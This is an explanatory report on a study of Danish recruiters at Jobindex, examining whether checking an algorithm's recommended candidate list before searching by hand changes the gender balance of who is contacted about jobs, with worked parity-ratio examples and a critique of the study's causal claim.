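# Human oversight of algorithmic candidate recommendations: does checking the list change the fairness of hiring?

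## How recruiters use a recommended list, and how its fairness is measured

Candidate recommendation software matches people to open jobs. It compares a job advertisement with the CVs in a database, scores each CV, and shows a recruiter a list of the best matches for that job, called a slate. Recruiters usually make the final decision. They can contact people from the slate, look through it and then search for others, or ignore it. Legislators and employers often rely on this human review to catch unfair results, such as slates with too few women or members of ethnic minorities. Testing whether it does so requires knowing how recruiters use a slate and having a way to measure the outcome.

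### One job, from advertisement to hire

The most direct evidence comes from the Danish job portal Jobindex. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how its recruiters work. An employer's advertisement enters a queue, and by the time a recruiter opens the job, the recommender has picked 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. It uses a model that predicts how well the text of a CV matches the text of the advertisement. Jobindex trained the model on earlier candidates' replies to recruiters' messages. Until 2021, the recruiters who chose those candidates could see names and photos, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model may have learned some of those recruiters' biases.

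The recruiter then either skips the slate (ignores it and searches by hand) or checks it (inspects at least part of it and usually searches by hand afterwards). Recruiters choose job by job, often based on how difficult the job looks and its industry. The search tool lets them search by keyword, job title and location, and filter by things like education or salary expectations. No AI ranks the results, which show each person's experience and skills but hide their name, photo, date of birth and gender.

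For an average job, a recruiter sees short summaries of about 106 CVs, opens 24 of the full CVs and contacts 23 people to encourage them to apply. About 15% of the people contacted reply positively, 14% reply negatively and the rest do not answer. The employer later interviews and hires, but Jobindex does not learn who was hired, which is the outcome that matters most to a job seeker.

A group's share can change at each of these steps, starting with who has put a CV online. The recommender's scores determine who reaches the slate and in what order, which matters because recruiters' attention runs out. In interviews for an earlier study, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), one recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV. When recruiters search by hand, their keywords determine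 who appears, and the interviewees pointed out that new recruiters may not know the right ones and that busy recruiters overlook people. Women and men may then reply to messages at different rates. The employer comes last, and agency staff recalled customers who did not want women with small children or anyone close to retirement.

Jobindex's recruiters do sourcing, which means finding people who have not applied. Screening means sorting the people who have. Research on human review covers both, and the difference affects how far results from one apply to the other. In screening, the employer knows exactly who the candidates were because they all applied. In sourcing, the pool is everyone in the database, and the people a recruiter passes over never learn that the job existed. A recruiter who is sourcing can also abandon a poor list and search elsewhere, while a reviewer with a fixed set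 of applications can only reorder them or reject some.

### The parity ratio

A simple way to compare the treatment of two groups is to divide one selection rate by the other. For women and men this gives the parity ratio:

parity ratio = (women selected ÷ women available) ÷ (men selected ÷ men available)

A ratio of 1 is parity. Below 1, women are under-represented among the people selected, and above 1 they are over-represented.

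Suppose that 10,000 women and 12,000 men are available, and that recruiters contact 80 of the women and 120 of the men. The contact rates are 0.8% and 1.0%, so the ratio is 0.8. Women make up 45% of the pool and 40% of those contacted. If the recruiters had contacted women and men at the same rate, about 91 of the 200 messages would have gone to women, so a ratio of 0.8 here means that about 11 fewer women heard about a job.

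"Selected" can refer to any step, so researchers can calculate one ratio for the people on the slate, another for those whose CVs recruiters opened and a third for those they contacted, and see where the ratio changes. Kaya and Bogers use the top-K to estimate what would happen without human review. If a recruiter contacted 20 people about a job, K is 20, and the top-K are the 20 highest-ranked people on that job's slate. This makes the recruiter's and the recommender's selections the same size.

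The ratio depends on who counts as "available". Suppose 50 women and 250 men in the same database are qualified for a job as an electrician, and a recruiter contacts 4 of the women and 20 of the men. Among qualified people, the recruiter contacted 8% of each group, so the ratio is 1. Among everyone in the database, the recruiter contacted 0.04% of women and 0.17% of men, so the ratio is 0.24. The first ratio shows whether this recruiter treated women and men with the right skills alike. The second shows how job opportunities are spread across everyone looking for work, so it also reflects all the reasons why so few women are electricians.

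Kaya and Bogers call their measure the conditional demographic (dis)parity (CDP) ratio. Their monthly figures compare recruiters' choices with all the CVs online that month, including those of unqualified candidates, although the measure's name suggests a comparison among qualified candidates. A ratio calculated this way depends on the mix of occupations among the jobs. If recruiters handle more electricians' jobs and fewer nursing jobs one month, the ratio will tend to fall even if nobody has changed how they choose.

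### The 80% rule

Researchers often judge a parity ratio against a threshold of 0.8, which comes from US guidelines on employee selection. The guidelines date from 1978 and are published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under these guidelines, federal agencies look for "adverse impact", a disadvantage that a selection procedure causes to a group. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, but not if it is above. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally show that the procedure is a valid way of choosing people for the job. The worked example above has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it is at the threshold.

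Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and could easily be chance. Numbers are usually small for a single job. With 20 contacts from the pool of 10,000 women and 12,000 men, contacting 9 women and 11 men gives a ratio of 0.98, while contacting 8 women and 12 men gives 0.8. Because one person can move the ratio from near parity to the threshold, studies pool many jobs before calculating it.

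Under the guidelines, the enforcement agencies look first at the result of the whole selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, they usually leave the separate steps alone. A skewed slate would therefore attract little attention so long as the recruiters made up for it later.

The EEOC called the threshold a "rule of thumb" when it said the rule applies to selection with AI, as JD Supra reported. Kaya and Bogers use it only for illustration and warn that a figure from American practice may not suit Europe. Its official standing in the United States is also in doubt. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.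 Rescinding the guidelines would not change the law behind them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs can still sue over a procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage.

### What people in the process consider fair

Similar selection rates for women and men are a form of group fairness. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) defines individual fairness as similar predictions for people with the same attributes. A recruiter can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, a recruiter could contact women and men at equal rates and still pass over a strong female candidate for a weaker one. A recruiter could also treat identical CVs the same way and still contact few women, because women in that field have had fewer chances to gain the experience the advertisement asks for. Kaya and Bogers warn that their own preferred measure, which compares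 only "qualified" people, can have this second problem, since past disadvantages can affect who counts as qualified.

For a 2025 study of how people involved in hiring understand fairness, researchers interviewed 10 recruiters and 16 other employees at Jobindex, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of client organisations. When asked to define fairness, most described it in individual terms, saying that anyone with the qualifications should get the same treatment, whatever their age, gender or origin.

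The answers changed when the interviewers asked people to judge a list of 20 qualified candidates that a recommender had suggested, and many now reasoned about groups. Job seekers, recruiters and company representatives proposed comparing the list with the pool of qualified people. A recruiter said that a list with 18 women would suggest a problem if the pool was half male, and a job seeker observed that a list of nurses split evenly between men and women would over-represent men. Several interviewees cared about rank, because a qualified person far down the list may never get a message. Four of the nine job seekers wanted diversity in age, gender or origin. Few interviewees supported equal quotas. One job seeker backed them fully and one company representative thought them necessary in some fields, but two other job seekers objected that strict quotas create new unfairness, for instance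 by shutting out qualified people.

Kaya and Bogers concluded that parity among the qualified was one of the measures that best matched these views. It is harder to measure than the whole-database parity behind their later monthly figures, because someone first has to decide who is qualified. The finding is limited because most of the interviewees had dealings with one Danish agency, seven of the nine job seekers were men, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

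### Human oversight and the two ways it can go wrong

Human oversight is a person's power to review, change or reject what an algorithm proposes before it takes effect. Kaya and Bogers describe its degrees using a scheme from Leila Methnani and colleagues. A human "in the loop" takes part in every decision, while a human "on the loop" watches and intervenes when necessary. Some systems, such as collision detection, act too fast for either. Kaya and Bogers place Jobindex's recruiters in the loop because they take part from start to finish and are responsible for the final set of contacts. On a literal reading, even a recruiter who skips the slate exercises this power, by rejecting it without reading it.

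Corrêa and colleagues find three arguments in the literature for oversight as a route to fairness: a person can correct an algorithm's errors and biases, be held responsible where software cannot, and consider circumstances that a fixed standard misses. Only the first argument predicts a change in the parity ratio. The objections that Corrêa and colleagues list also apply to it: reviewers may rely too heavily on the system, lack the time to think, or not know enough to challenge what it proposes.

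Such heavy reliance is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and fell behind inexperienced ones when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua calls the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Alain Lacroux and Christelle Martin-Lacroux, whom Kaya and Bogers also cite, found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI. Lower trust is aversion only if the advice was worth taking, so telling aversion from sound judgement requires some measure of the advice's quality.

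These tendencies lead to opposed expectations about what a reviewer does to a skewed slate. The hopeful expectation is that the reviewer notices that good candidates are missing and puts them back. The pessimistic one is that the reviewer passes the skew on and adds a preference of their own. Suppose that the pool of 10,000 women and 12,000 men yields a slate of 35 women and 65 men, a parity ratio of 0.65, and that a recruiter contacts 20 people from it:

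| People contacted from the slate | Parity ratio | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 women, 11 men | 0.98 | Corrects nearly all of the skew |
| 7 women, 13 men | 0.65 | Passes the skew on |
| 5 women, 15 men | 0.40 | Adds to the skew |

The overall ratio of women's chances to men's is the product of the ratios at each step. In the bottom row, a woman on the slate had 0.62 times a man's chance of a message, and multiplying that by the 0.65 ratio for getting onto the slate gives 0.40. A recruiter who contacts women and men from the slate at the same rate leaves the recommender's ratio unchanged. To correct it, the recruiter has to choose women from the slate at a higher rate than men or find more women elsewhere. That is hard for someone who cannot see the candidates' gender, and Kaya and Bogers noted that none of the recruiters in the 2025 interviews considered whether they would be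 able to spot a skewed list unaided.

The list limits the outcome less when recruiters also search by hand, because they can find people who were never on it. A recruiter who distrusts the recommender and skips its list replaces the list's skew with the skew of their own searches. If the list was more balanced than those searches, skipping it makes the outcome worse.

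## What happened when Danish recruiters skipped or checked the list

Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters at Jobindex skipped the slate in 21,695 jobs and checked it in 37,070. Kaya and Bogers compared the people the recruiters contacted. Women were under-represented in both sets of jobs, but less so when recruiters had checked the slate. The recommender's top picks were less balanced than the recruiters' choices in either set.

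Recruiters chose which slates to check, rather than being assigned them at random, so this is a quasi-experiment. The jobs with checked and unchecked slates may have differed in ways that affect the ratio.

### How the recommender scores a CV

The recommender is a cross-encoder, a model that processes two texts together and gives the pair a single score. It is based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained partly to predict whether one sentence follows another. Kaya and Bogers (2023), in *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting*, replaced the two sentences with a CV and a job description, and trained the model further on past matches and mismatches. The cross-encoder did better on past data and in live tests than a common alternative, which converts each text into a list of numbers separately and then measures how similar the two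 lists are.

A model trained this way can learn which careers suit which jobs without anyone writing rules for it. The developers planned to use 100,000 positions that Jobindex's consultants had matched by hand over ten years, according to the University of Copenhagen's *New project will crack the code to effective job matching with AI*. Most of that decade came before Jobindex hid names and photos, so the model could have picked up biases from the consultants' matches.

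Jobindex did not retrain the model during the 27 months, so any change in its slates came from the jobs or the CVs. Kaya and Bogers chose a slate of 100 places based on how many people recruiters usually viewed per job across 33,569 earlier jobs. A recruiter who relied on the slate alone could therefore see about as many people as usual.

### How recruiters search by hand

Bogers and Kaya (2021) watched five Jobindex recruiters at work before the recommender existed, as reported in *An Exploration of the Information Seeking Behavior of Recruiters*. The search engine already filled in the job's location and an automatically assigned job category, and showed matching CVs. Recruiters looked at the top of this list and then added keywords or job titles. If they got too few results, they removed the category or widened the search, and if too many, they added more specific terms.

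Most of the recruiters wanted a shortlist of about 20 people, because only about 10% of the people they messaged replied. Jobindex now tells recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people, depending on the job. Clients who paid for the light service got at most an hour of searching, while those who paid for the regular service got three to four hours. One recruiter estimated that he rewrote his search about four times for a light job and 15 times for a regular one. *From Queries to Candidates* (Bogers, Kaya and Gäde, 2025), a later analysis of nearly 18,000 search tasks, also found that recruiters usually ran several searches per session and spent more time on each search as the session went on.

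Searches like these can favour men even when the recruiter does not know anyone's gender. Three of the five recruiters considered the salary filter one of the most useful, and another filtered by management experience instead. If women in a field ask for lower pay or have held fewer management posts, these filters will remove more of them. Keywords can have the same effect if women and men describe similar work differently.

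### The jobs, the people and the calculation

Recruiters completed 66,654 jobs during the study period. Kaya and Bogers left out those that several recruiters had worked on, because they wanted to study the effect of individual recruiters. That left 58,765 jobs and 1,348,916 contacts. A person contacted about several jobs was counted each time.

Many CVs did not state a gender. Jobindex stopped asking for it in September 2021 so that recruiters would not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers inferred the missing genders from first names. They used about 600,000 records with both a name and a stated gender, and assigned each name the gender that most often went with it. In a test on people whose gender was known, the method labelled 94.5% of them, almost always correctly. For the people it labelled, its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 99.25 out of 100.

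About 41% of the CVs in the database stated a gender, and for another 36% it was inferred from the first name. The remaining 23% were excluded from ratios comparing women with men because their gender was unknown. When Kaya and Bogers used only the stated genders, the ratios changed slightly but the trends held. They warn that guessing gender from names may produce more errors for people from some cultural backgrounds than others.

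The main results are averages of 27 monthly ratios, so a quiet month counts as much as a busy one. Each ratio is pooled over all the jobs of one kind. Kaya and Bogers used a permutation test to check whether a difference between two averages could be due to chance. The test randomly swaps the paired monthly figures 100,000 times and counts how often a gap that large appears.

The study covers gender but not age or ethnicity. Age may matter more to the job seekers. Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 of them to find people to interview, and 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. They suspected age far more often than any other cause, with gender second.

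Jobindex also has a stake in the results. It leads the project behind the study, FairMatch, which has a grant of 1.24 million kroner from Innovation Fund Denmark, according to the IT University of Copenhagen. Only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data. In 2024 he said the research had "a huge potential" for the company's business, according to the university's *AI driven job matching has a bias problem*. However, the findings do not reflect well on Jobindex's recommender.

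### The recommender alone and the recruiter alone

The table gives the average parity ratios. "Viewed" means a person's short summary appeared on the recruiter's screen, and "clicked" means the recruiter opened the full CV.

| People counted | Recommender alone, all jobs | Skipped jobs | Checked jobs, overall | Checked jobs, people from the slate | Checked jobs, people from later searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
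| Full slate of 100 | 0.642 | – | 0.659 | – | – |
| Top-K | 0.699 | – | 0.710 | – | – |
| Viewed | – | 0.687 | 0.734 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| Clicked | – | 0.693 | 0.783 | 0.743 | 0.792 |
| Contacted | – | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.791 | 0.876 |
| Number of jobs | 58,765 | 21,695 | 37,070 | 37,070 | 37,070 |

Across all jobs, a woman in the database was 0.642 times as likely as a man to appear on a slate. The ratio was 0.699 for the top-K candidates, so the skew was somewhat weaker near the top of the list. This helps because recruiters become less attentive as they scroll.

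Recruiters who skipped the list and searched by hand scored 0.813, better than the 0.699 for the top-K, the stand-in for no human review. The 0.8 threshold from the American guidelines falls between the two scores. The difference of 0.114 is statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Kaya and Bogers conclude that full automation risks widening gender gaps.

### Checked jobs compared with skipped jobs

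In checked jobs, the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.854, the highest overall figure of the three and 0.041 above the ratio in skipped jobs (0.813). The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, significant at the 5% level, but 0.063 is the difference between skipped jobs and the people found by later searches in checked jobs (0.876). The figure was probably copied to the wrong place. The slates in checked jobs were slightly more balanced than average before any recruiter looked at them, which suggests that the two sets of jobs were not quite alike.

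These differences are small for any one job. Women made up about 48% of the people in the database whose gender was known. Suppose a recruiter contacts 23 people, the average number, all of known gender. At parity, 11 would be women. Using the average ratios from the table, about 9.0 would be women if the recommender chose alone, 9.8 in a skipped job and 10.1 in a checked job. At these rates, recruiters would contact roughly one more woman for every three or four checked jobs than for the same number of skipped jobs, but would still be almost one woman per job short of parity.

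In checked jobs, the ratio was 0.791 for people recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 for people they found by searching afterwards. The overall ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the second figure, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the contacts came from the later searches, so "human plus AI" at Jobindex mostly meant a person searching by hand after looking at a list.

Recruiters corrected some of the slate's skew. In checked jobs, the ratio rose from 0.659 for the full slate to 0.791 for the people they contacted from it, about two-fifths of the way to parity. That rise implies that a woman on the slate was about 1.2 times as likely as a man to get a message, though some of the difference could come from the job mix if recruiters used the slate more in fields with many women. The people contacted from the slate were still slightly less balanced by gender than those recruiters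 found by hand in skipped jobs.

### "More than the sum of its parts"

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of person and algorithm is "more than the sum of its parts". As a rough illustration, suppose a quarter of the contacts in checked jobs had come straight from the top of the slate, at a ratio of 0.71, and the rest from ordinary searches like those in skipped jobs, at 0.813. The overall ratio would have been about 0.79. The actual ratio was 0.854, higher than that of either source.

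In this calculation, about 30% of the extra balance comes from recruiters choosing well from the list. The other 70% comes from their later searches, which were more balanced than the searches in skipped jobs. Since most of the gain at Jobindex was in people recruiters found outside the list, catching the algorithm's mistakes was probably not the main way human oversight helped.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at a skewed slate could lead to a more balanced search through "inspiration or influence" from the recommended candidates, but they could not determine how this worked, and they say that tracing a subconscious effect would be challenging at best. One plausible explanation is that the recommended CVs gave recruiters new search terms. In the 2021 study, two of the five recruiters took new terms from the CVs in their results, because job seekers and employers often use different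 words for the same skill. Two others got ideas for job titles from the search box's automatic suggestions. A model that compares whole texts could recommend suitable people whose CVs lack the expected keywords, and recruiters could then search for others like them. Nobody has tested this explanation at Jobindex, and it assumes that checking the slate caused the difference.

### From viewed to contacted

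In both skipped and checked jobs, the ratio rises from viewed to clicked to contacted, so the group becomes more balanced at each step. In skipped jobs, the ratio barely changes between the people whose summaries recruiters saw (0.687) and those whose CVs they opened (0.693), then rises to 0.813 for those they contacted. In checked jobs the rise is more even, from 0.734 to 0.783 to 0.854.

Kaya and Bogers attribute this to effort, arguing that more deliberation leads to fairer choices. Recruiters glance at a summary, give a full CV more attention, and think most carefully about whether to contact someone. Kaya and Bogers add that recruiters may be aiming, consciously or not, for a more diverse shortlist.

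The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the study uses how far a candidate got as a proxy for effort and does not measure how long recruiters spent on each one. The recruiters were also not supposed to know which candidates were women, though they may sometimes have been able to tell. The masking that Kaya and Bogers describe applies to search results, and job seekers can attach their own CV as a PDF, but recruiters seldom opened these files in 2021.

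Other explanations do not involve gender. Women may have been better matches, on average, among the people a search turned up. If broad searches bring in many unsuitable men, a recruiter who removes unsuitable people will raise the ratio without thinking about balance. The job mix could also contribute, if recruiters contacted a larger share of the people they viewed in fields with many women.

If deliberation matters, the ratio should fall when recruiters are rushed. Jobindex tells them to spend less time per job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible reason why the monthly ratios vary so much, but they did not compare the ratios with workload figures. Workload also cannot explain changes in the recommender's own slates, which depend only on the incoming jobs and the CVs online.

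### Differences between occupations

The monthly ratios partly reflect which jobs Jobindex was filling, so Kaya and Bogers also calculated a ratio within each of 87 job categories. Each ratio compares women and men whose CVs an automatic classifier had placed in that category, which comes closer to comparing people with similar qualifications.

Women were over-represented among contacted candidates in 13 categories, or 15%. In the other 85%, the balance favoured men. That count treats small and large gaps alike, and the gaps varied widely, as these examples from the most female-dominated and male-dominated categories show:

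| Job category | Make-up of the CVs | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63% women | 3.19 |
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Secretary and reception | 78% women | 1.01 |
| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Executive management and boards | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Iron and metal | 81% men | 0.49 |
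| Telecommunications and data communication | 76% men | 0.37 |

The highest ratios are also the least certain. The standard error is 0.52 for hairdressing and 0.44 for medical secretaries, compared with 0.02 for nurses and 0.01 for electricians.

Five of the ten most female-dominated categories had a ratio below 1, meaning recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women even in fields like nursing and childcare. Of the ten most male-dominated categories, only executive management had a ratio above 1, and the other nine ranged from 0.37 to 0.77.

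Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may know about these imbalances and overcompensate for them, which could explain the extra men in childcare and the extra women in executive management. But overcompensating recruiters should also have favoured women among electricians and metalworkers, and instead they favoured men. A general tendency to favour men fits more of the categories.

These figures also show that a shortage of women in the trades cannot fully explain the low overall ratios, because that shortage alone would not lower a ratio calculated within a single trade. But the categories are broad, and women and men in the same one may have different experience or want different work. Kaya and Bogers leave a closer comparison based on qualifications to future research. They also did not split the occupational results by whether recruiters checked the slate, so it is unclear whether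 checking was associated with more balance among electricians, nurses or both.

### Differences between recruiters

Kaya and Bogers built a statistical model of the jobs each Jobindex recruiter had handled, taking into account the recruiter's experience, the complexity of the job and several measures of gender skew. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the parity ratio. The rest was between jobs, including jobs handled by the same recruiter. Looking for biased recruiters would therefore probably not have made the process much fairer.

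They suggest that this may be because all the recruiters use the same search engine, which standardises their work. Chance is probably another reason, because with so few contacts per job, much of the variation between jobs is noise. Even a small share of the total variation could still reflect consistent differences between recruiters that would show up over hundreds of jobs. This is hard to judge because the paper omits the details of the model, on the grounds that the share was so small.

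### Changes over time

In jobs where recruiters checked the list, the balance improved over the 27 months, and the trend was statistically significant at every stage from the slate to the contacted candidates. The only explanation Kaya and Bogers could think of was that recruiters needed time to learn the slate's strengths and weaknesses.

Recruiters needed time to get used to the recommender. A companion study of 41,390 jobs over 17 months found that old habits and distrust of AI held back the recommender's use at first, according to a summary by NERDS, the authors' research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. But learning cannot fully explain the trend, because the slates in checked jobs also became more balanced, and the recommender produces those before a recruiter sees them. Either the CVs and the incoming jobs changed, or recruiters began to check slates for different kinds of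 jobs.

Other results also point to the CVs. Across all jobs, the top-K ratio rose by about 0.002 a month, or nearly 0.06 over the whole period, although the model stayed the same. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to a change in the make-up of the database. In skipped jobs, the ratio for contacted candidates also rose, by about 0.003 a month, but it varied too much to rule out chance (p = 0.28). Contacts in skipped jobs were close to parity in the last two months, and recruiters had not received any training that would explain this.

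### Replies, and the missing hires

The balance of a job's contacts had almost no relationship to the share of them who replied positively. Across about 57,000 jobs, Kaya and Bogers found a correlation of 0.067 between the parity ratio and that share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Parity accounted for about 0.45% of the variation in positive replies. An employer might worry that a more balanced set of contacts would include weaker matches, and Jobindex can test this only through candidates' replies.

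The link was slightly positive, so jobs with more balanced contacts did not get fewer positive replies. Kaya and Bogers take this to suggest that the expected trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weak. But positive replies are limited evidence of match quality, because an employer may still consider an interested person unsuitable. The comparison is also across different jobs, so it does not show what would happen to replies if a recruiter contacted more women for the same job.

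The study covers contacts and replies but not hires. A typical job produces three or four interested people, and Kaya and Bogers do not report how many of them are women. The employer then chooses among those who apply and any applicants who found the advertisement on their own. The ratio of 0.854 among contacted candidates could shrink or grow at either step. In the 2025 interviews, one recruiter suggested extending the fairness measures to the people who applied, which would cover one of these steps.

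## Whether checking the list caused the difference

Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the slate before searching "has a beneficial effect" on gender balance, and the abstract NERDS posted for the published paper keeps those words. This causal claim holds only if recruiters who checked the slate would have contacted fewer women for the same jobs had they skipped it. Nobody can observe that directly, because recruiters either checked the slate for a given job or skipped it, but the published figures contain several clues.

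### A gap that existed before recruiters looked

Recruiters often decided whether to check the list based on the job's industry and difficulty, so the checked jobs may have differed from the skipped ones. The slates of recommended candidates can help test this, because the recommender produced one for every job, whether or not the recruiter read it. Checking could not change who was on the slate, so any difference between the slates for checked and skipped jobs must come from the jobs themselves or from the CVs online at the time. Timing is unlikely to explain a difference, because each month counts equally in both averages.

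Kaya and Bogers report the average ratio for the slates in all jobs (0.642) and in checked jobs (0.659), but not in skipped jobs. Recruiters checked the slate in 63% of jobs, so the missing figure follows roughly from a weighted average:

0.642 ≈ (0.63 × 0.659) + (0.37 × ratio in skipped jobs)

The calculation gives about 0.613, and about 0.680 for the top-K. Neither figure appears in the paper, and both are approximate because the calculation treats averages of monthly ratios as if they came from a single pool of jobs.

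| People counted | Skipped jobs | Checked jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full slate of 100 | about 0.613 | 0.659 | about 0.046 |
| Top-K | about 0.680 | 0.710 | about 0.030 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 | 0.041 |

The slates in checked jobs were therefore more balanced by 0.03 to 0.05 before any recruiter saw them, which is about the size of the 0.041 gap in contacts. If the difference between the jobs affected contacts as much as it affected slates, checking would explain at most about 0.011 of that gap, and possibly none of it.

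The gap in the slates may not have carried over fully to contacts, because recruiters find many people the recommender does not, and the recommender may follow the gender divide between occupations more closely than recruiters do. If only half of the gap carried over, checking would still account for 0.018 to 0.026. The figures are consistent with a real benefit, but probably a smaller one than the raw comparison suggests.

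The error in the paper's text matters because a gap in contacts of 0.063 would be too large for the slates to explain, even if the whole difference between them carried over. Kaya and Bogers report that the lead of the later searches, for which 0.063 is the correct figure, is significant at the 1% level, and that the gap in contacts is significant only at the 5% level. The different levels suggest that they tested the two separately and miscopied only the size of the gap. Either way, a significance test can show only that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, not whether the slate or the choice of jobs produced it.

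The estimates for skipped jobs also strengthen the study's finding that recruiters chose more balanced groups than the recommender would have. Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters' contacts in skipped jobs with the recommender's top-K in all jobs. Comparing them with the top-K in the same skipped jobs is stricter, and it widens the recruiters' lead from 0.114 to about 0.133. The corresponding lead in checked jobs is 0.144. The job mix cannot explain these last two leads, because both sides of each comparison cover the same jobs, with the same number of people per job. The evidence for this finding is much firmer than the evidence that reading the list helped recruiters choose more balanced groups.

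### How the job mix can create a gap

The job mix can easily change the ratio. Suppose a database holds the CVs of 6,000 women and 4,000 men who do office work, and 2,000 women and 8,000 men who work in the trades. Recruiters contact 20 people about each job, in proportion to the numbers of women and men in that field. They therefore message 12 women and 8 men about each office job, and 4 women and 16 men about each trades job. Within each field, women and men are equally likely to be contacted.

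| Mix of 100 jobs | Women contacted | Men contacted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 office, 40 trades | 880 | 1,120 | 1.18 |
| 40 office, 60 trades | 720 | 1,280 | 0.84 |

The ratio differs by 0.34 even though the recruiters behave identically. In this example, increasing the share of office jobs from 38% to 41% raises the ratio from 0.81 to 0.86, slightly more than the gap at Jobindex. Most of Jobindex's 87 job categories are less lopsided than these trades, so producing the gap there would probably take a larger shift in the job mix, though the shift would not have to be dramatic.

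Such a shift is plausible because some Jobindex recruiters specialise by field. Of the five recruiters whom Bogers and Kaya watched in 2021, two specialised in IT and two mainly in accounting and finance. If recruiters in male-dominated fields were slower to overcome the early distrust that NERDS described, a larger share of the checked jobs would have been in fields with many women. Kaya and Bogers do not report how often recruiters checked the slate in each industry, so this remains a possibility.

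The search time a client has paid for could also affect the comparison. A recruiter with four hours instead of one can read the slate and still consider each candidate carefully. If careful consideration leads to more balanced contacts, as Kaya and Bogers argue, then checking would be associated with balance even if the slate had no effect. Comparing the slates cannot reveal this problem, because the recommender's output does not depend on how long the recruiter has. Recruiters might instead use the slate as a shortcut when they are short of time, and the raw comparison would then understate the benefit of checking.

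Jobindex could address much of this with its existing records. Researchers could calculate the gap between checked and skipped jobs within each of the 87 categories, then average those gaps so that each category has the same weight for checked jobs as for skipped ones. They could do the same for difficulty, since *From Queries to Candidates* already sorted the portal's search tasks by type and complexity. Comparing recruiters who usually check with those who usually skip would help less, because recruiters pick their own jobs from the queue and tend to specialise.

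### What recruiters picked from the slate

Recruiters' choices from the slate provide separate evidence. In checked jobs, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the top-K to 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the slate. Both figures come from checked jobs, so differences between checked and skipped jobs cannot explain the rise. The rise looks like a correction by the recruiters, but rank may explain some of it.

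The top of the slate was already more balanced than the rest. K is 23 on average, but recruiters took only about six people from the slate. Kaya and Bogers interviewed a Jobindex employee who described starting at the top of a list and collecting qualified candidates, so that equally qualified people on the second page missed out. If recruiters work this way, their six choices should be compared with the top six on the slate instead of the top 23.

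Kaya and Bogers do not report a ratio for the top six, but the trend allows a rough estimate. Cutting the slate from 100 people to 23, about a quarter, raised the ratio by 0.05. If cutting it to a quarter again had the same effect, the top six would have a ratio of about 0.76. More than half of the rise from 0.710 to 0.791 would then reflect the recommender's ranking rather than any judgement by the recruiter about balance.

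The people whose summaries recruiters viewed on the slate had a ratio of 0.650, close to the 0.659 for the full slate and well below the ratio for the top-K. Recruiters therefore probably scrolled well past the top and saw many of the people lower down, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. They may still have picked mainly from the top.

The job mix can also affect this comparison, because recruiters take more people from some slates than from others. Suppose that a recruiter using the database of office and trades workers contacts 20 people for one job of each kind. The top 20 on each slate match the field and together include 16 women and 24 men, which is parity for this database. The recruiter takes ten people from the office slate and five from the trades slate, in the proportions of each field, and finds the rest by searching. The 15 people from the slates are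 7 women and 8 men, which raises the ratio from 1 to 1.31 even though the recruiter did not favour women on either slate.

The same problem affects the evidence on rank. Every job adds 100 people to the figure for the full slate, but jobs with more contacts add more people to the top-K. If recruiters contact more people in fields with many women, the top-K will look more balanced even if rank makes no difference.

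Researchers could settle both points with Jobindex's records. For each job, they could compare the people a recruiter took from the slate with the same number of people at the top of that slate. If the recruiter took six, they would compare those six with the top six. Any remaining rise would come from the recruiter's choices, although those choices might have nothing to do with gender.

### Why later searches can look more balanced

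Recruiters' searches produced a ratio of 0.876 when they had checked the slate first and 0.813 when they had skipped it. Part of this difference could come from who is left to find after recruiters use the slate. They have no reason to contact someone twice about the same job, so their searches won't add anyone they have already taken from the slate. If they take mostly men from it, women will make up a larger share of the remaining candidates.

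Suppose that a database has equal numbers of women and men, and that a recruiter would contact the same 20 people about a job with or without the slate:

| How the recruiter finds them | Women | Men | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the slate, finds all 20 by searching | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Checks the slate, takes 5 from it | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Then finds 15 by searching | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Total after checking | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |

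The later search looks more balanced than the search without a slate, but the same people hear about the job either way. Checking only moved three of the men and two of the women from one row to another.

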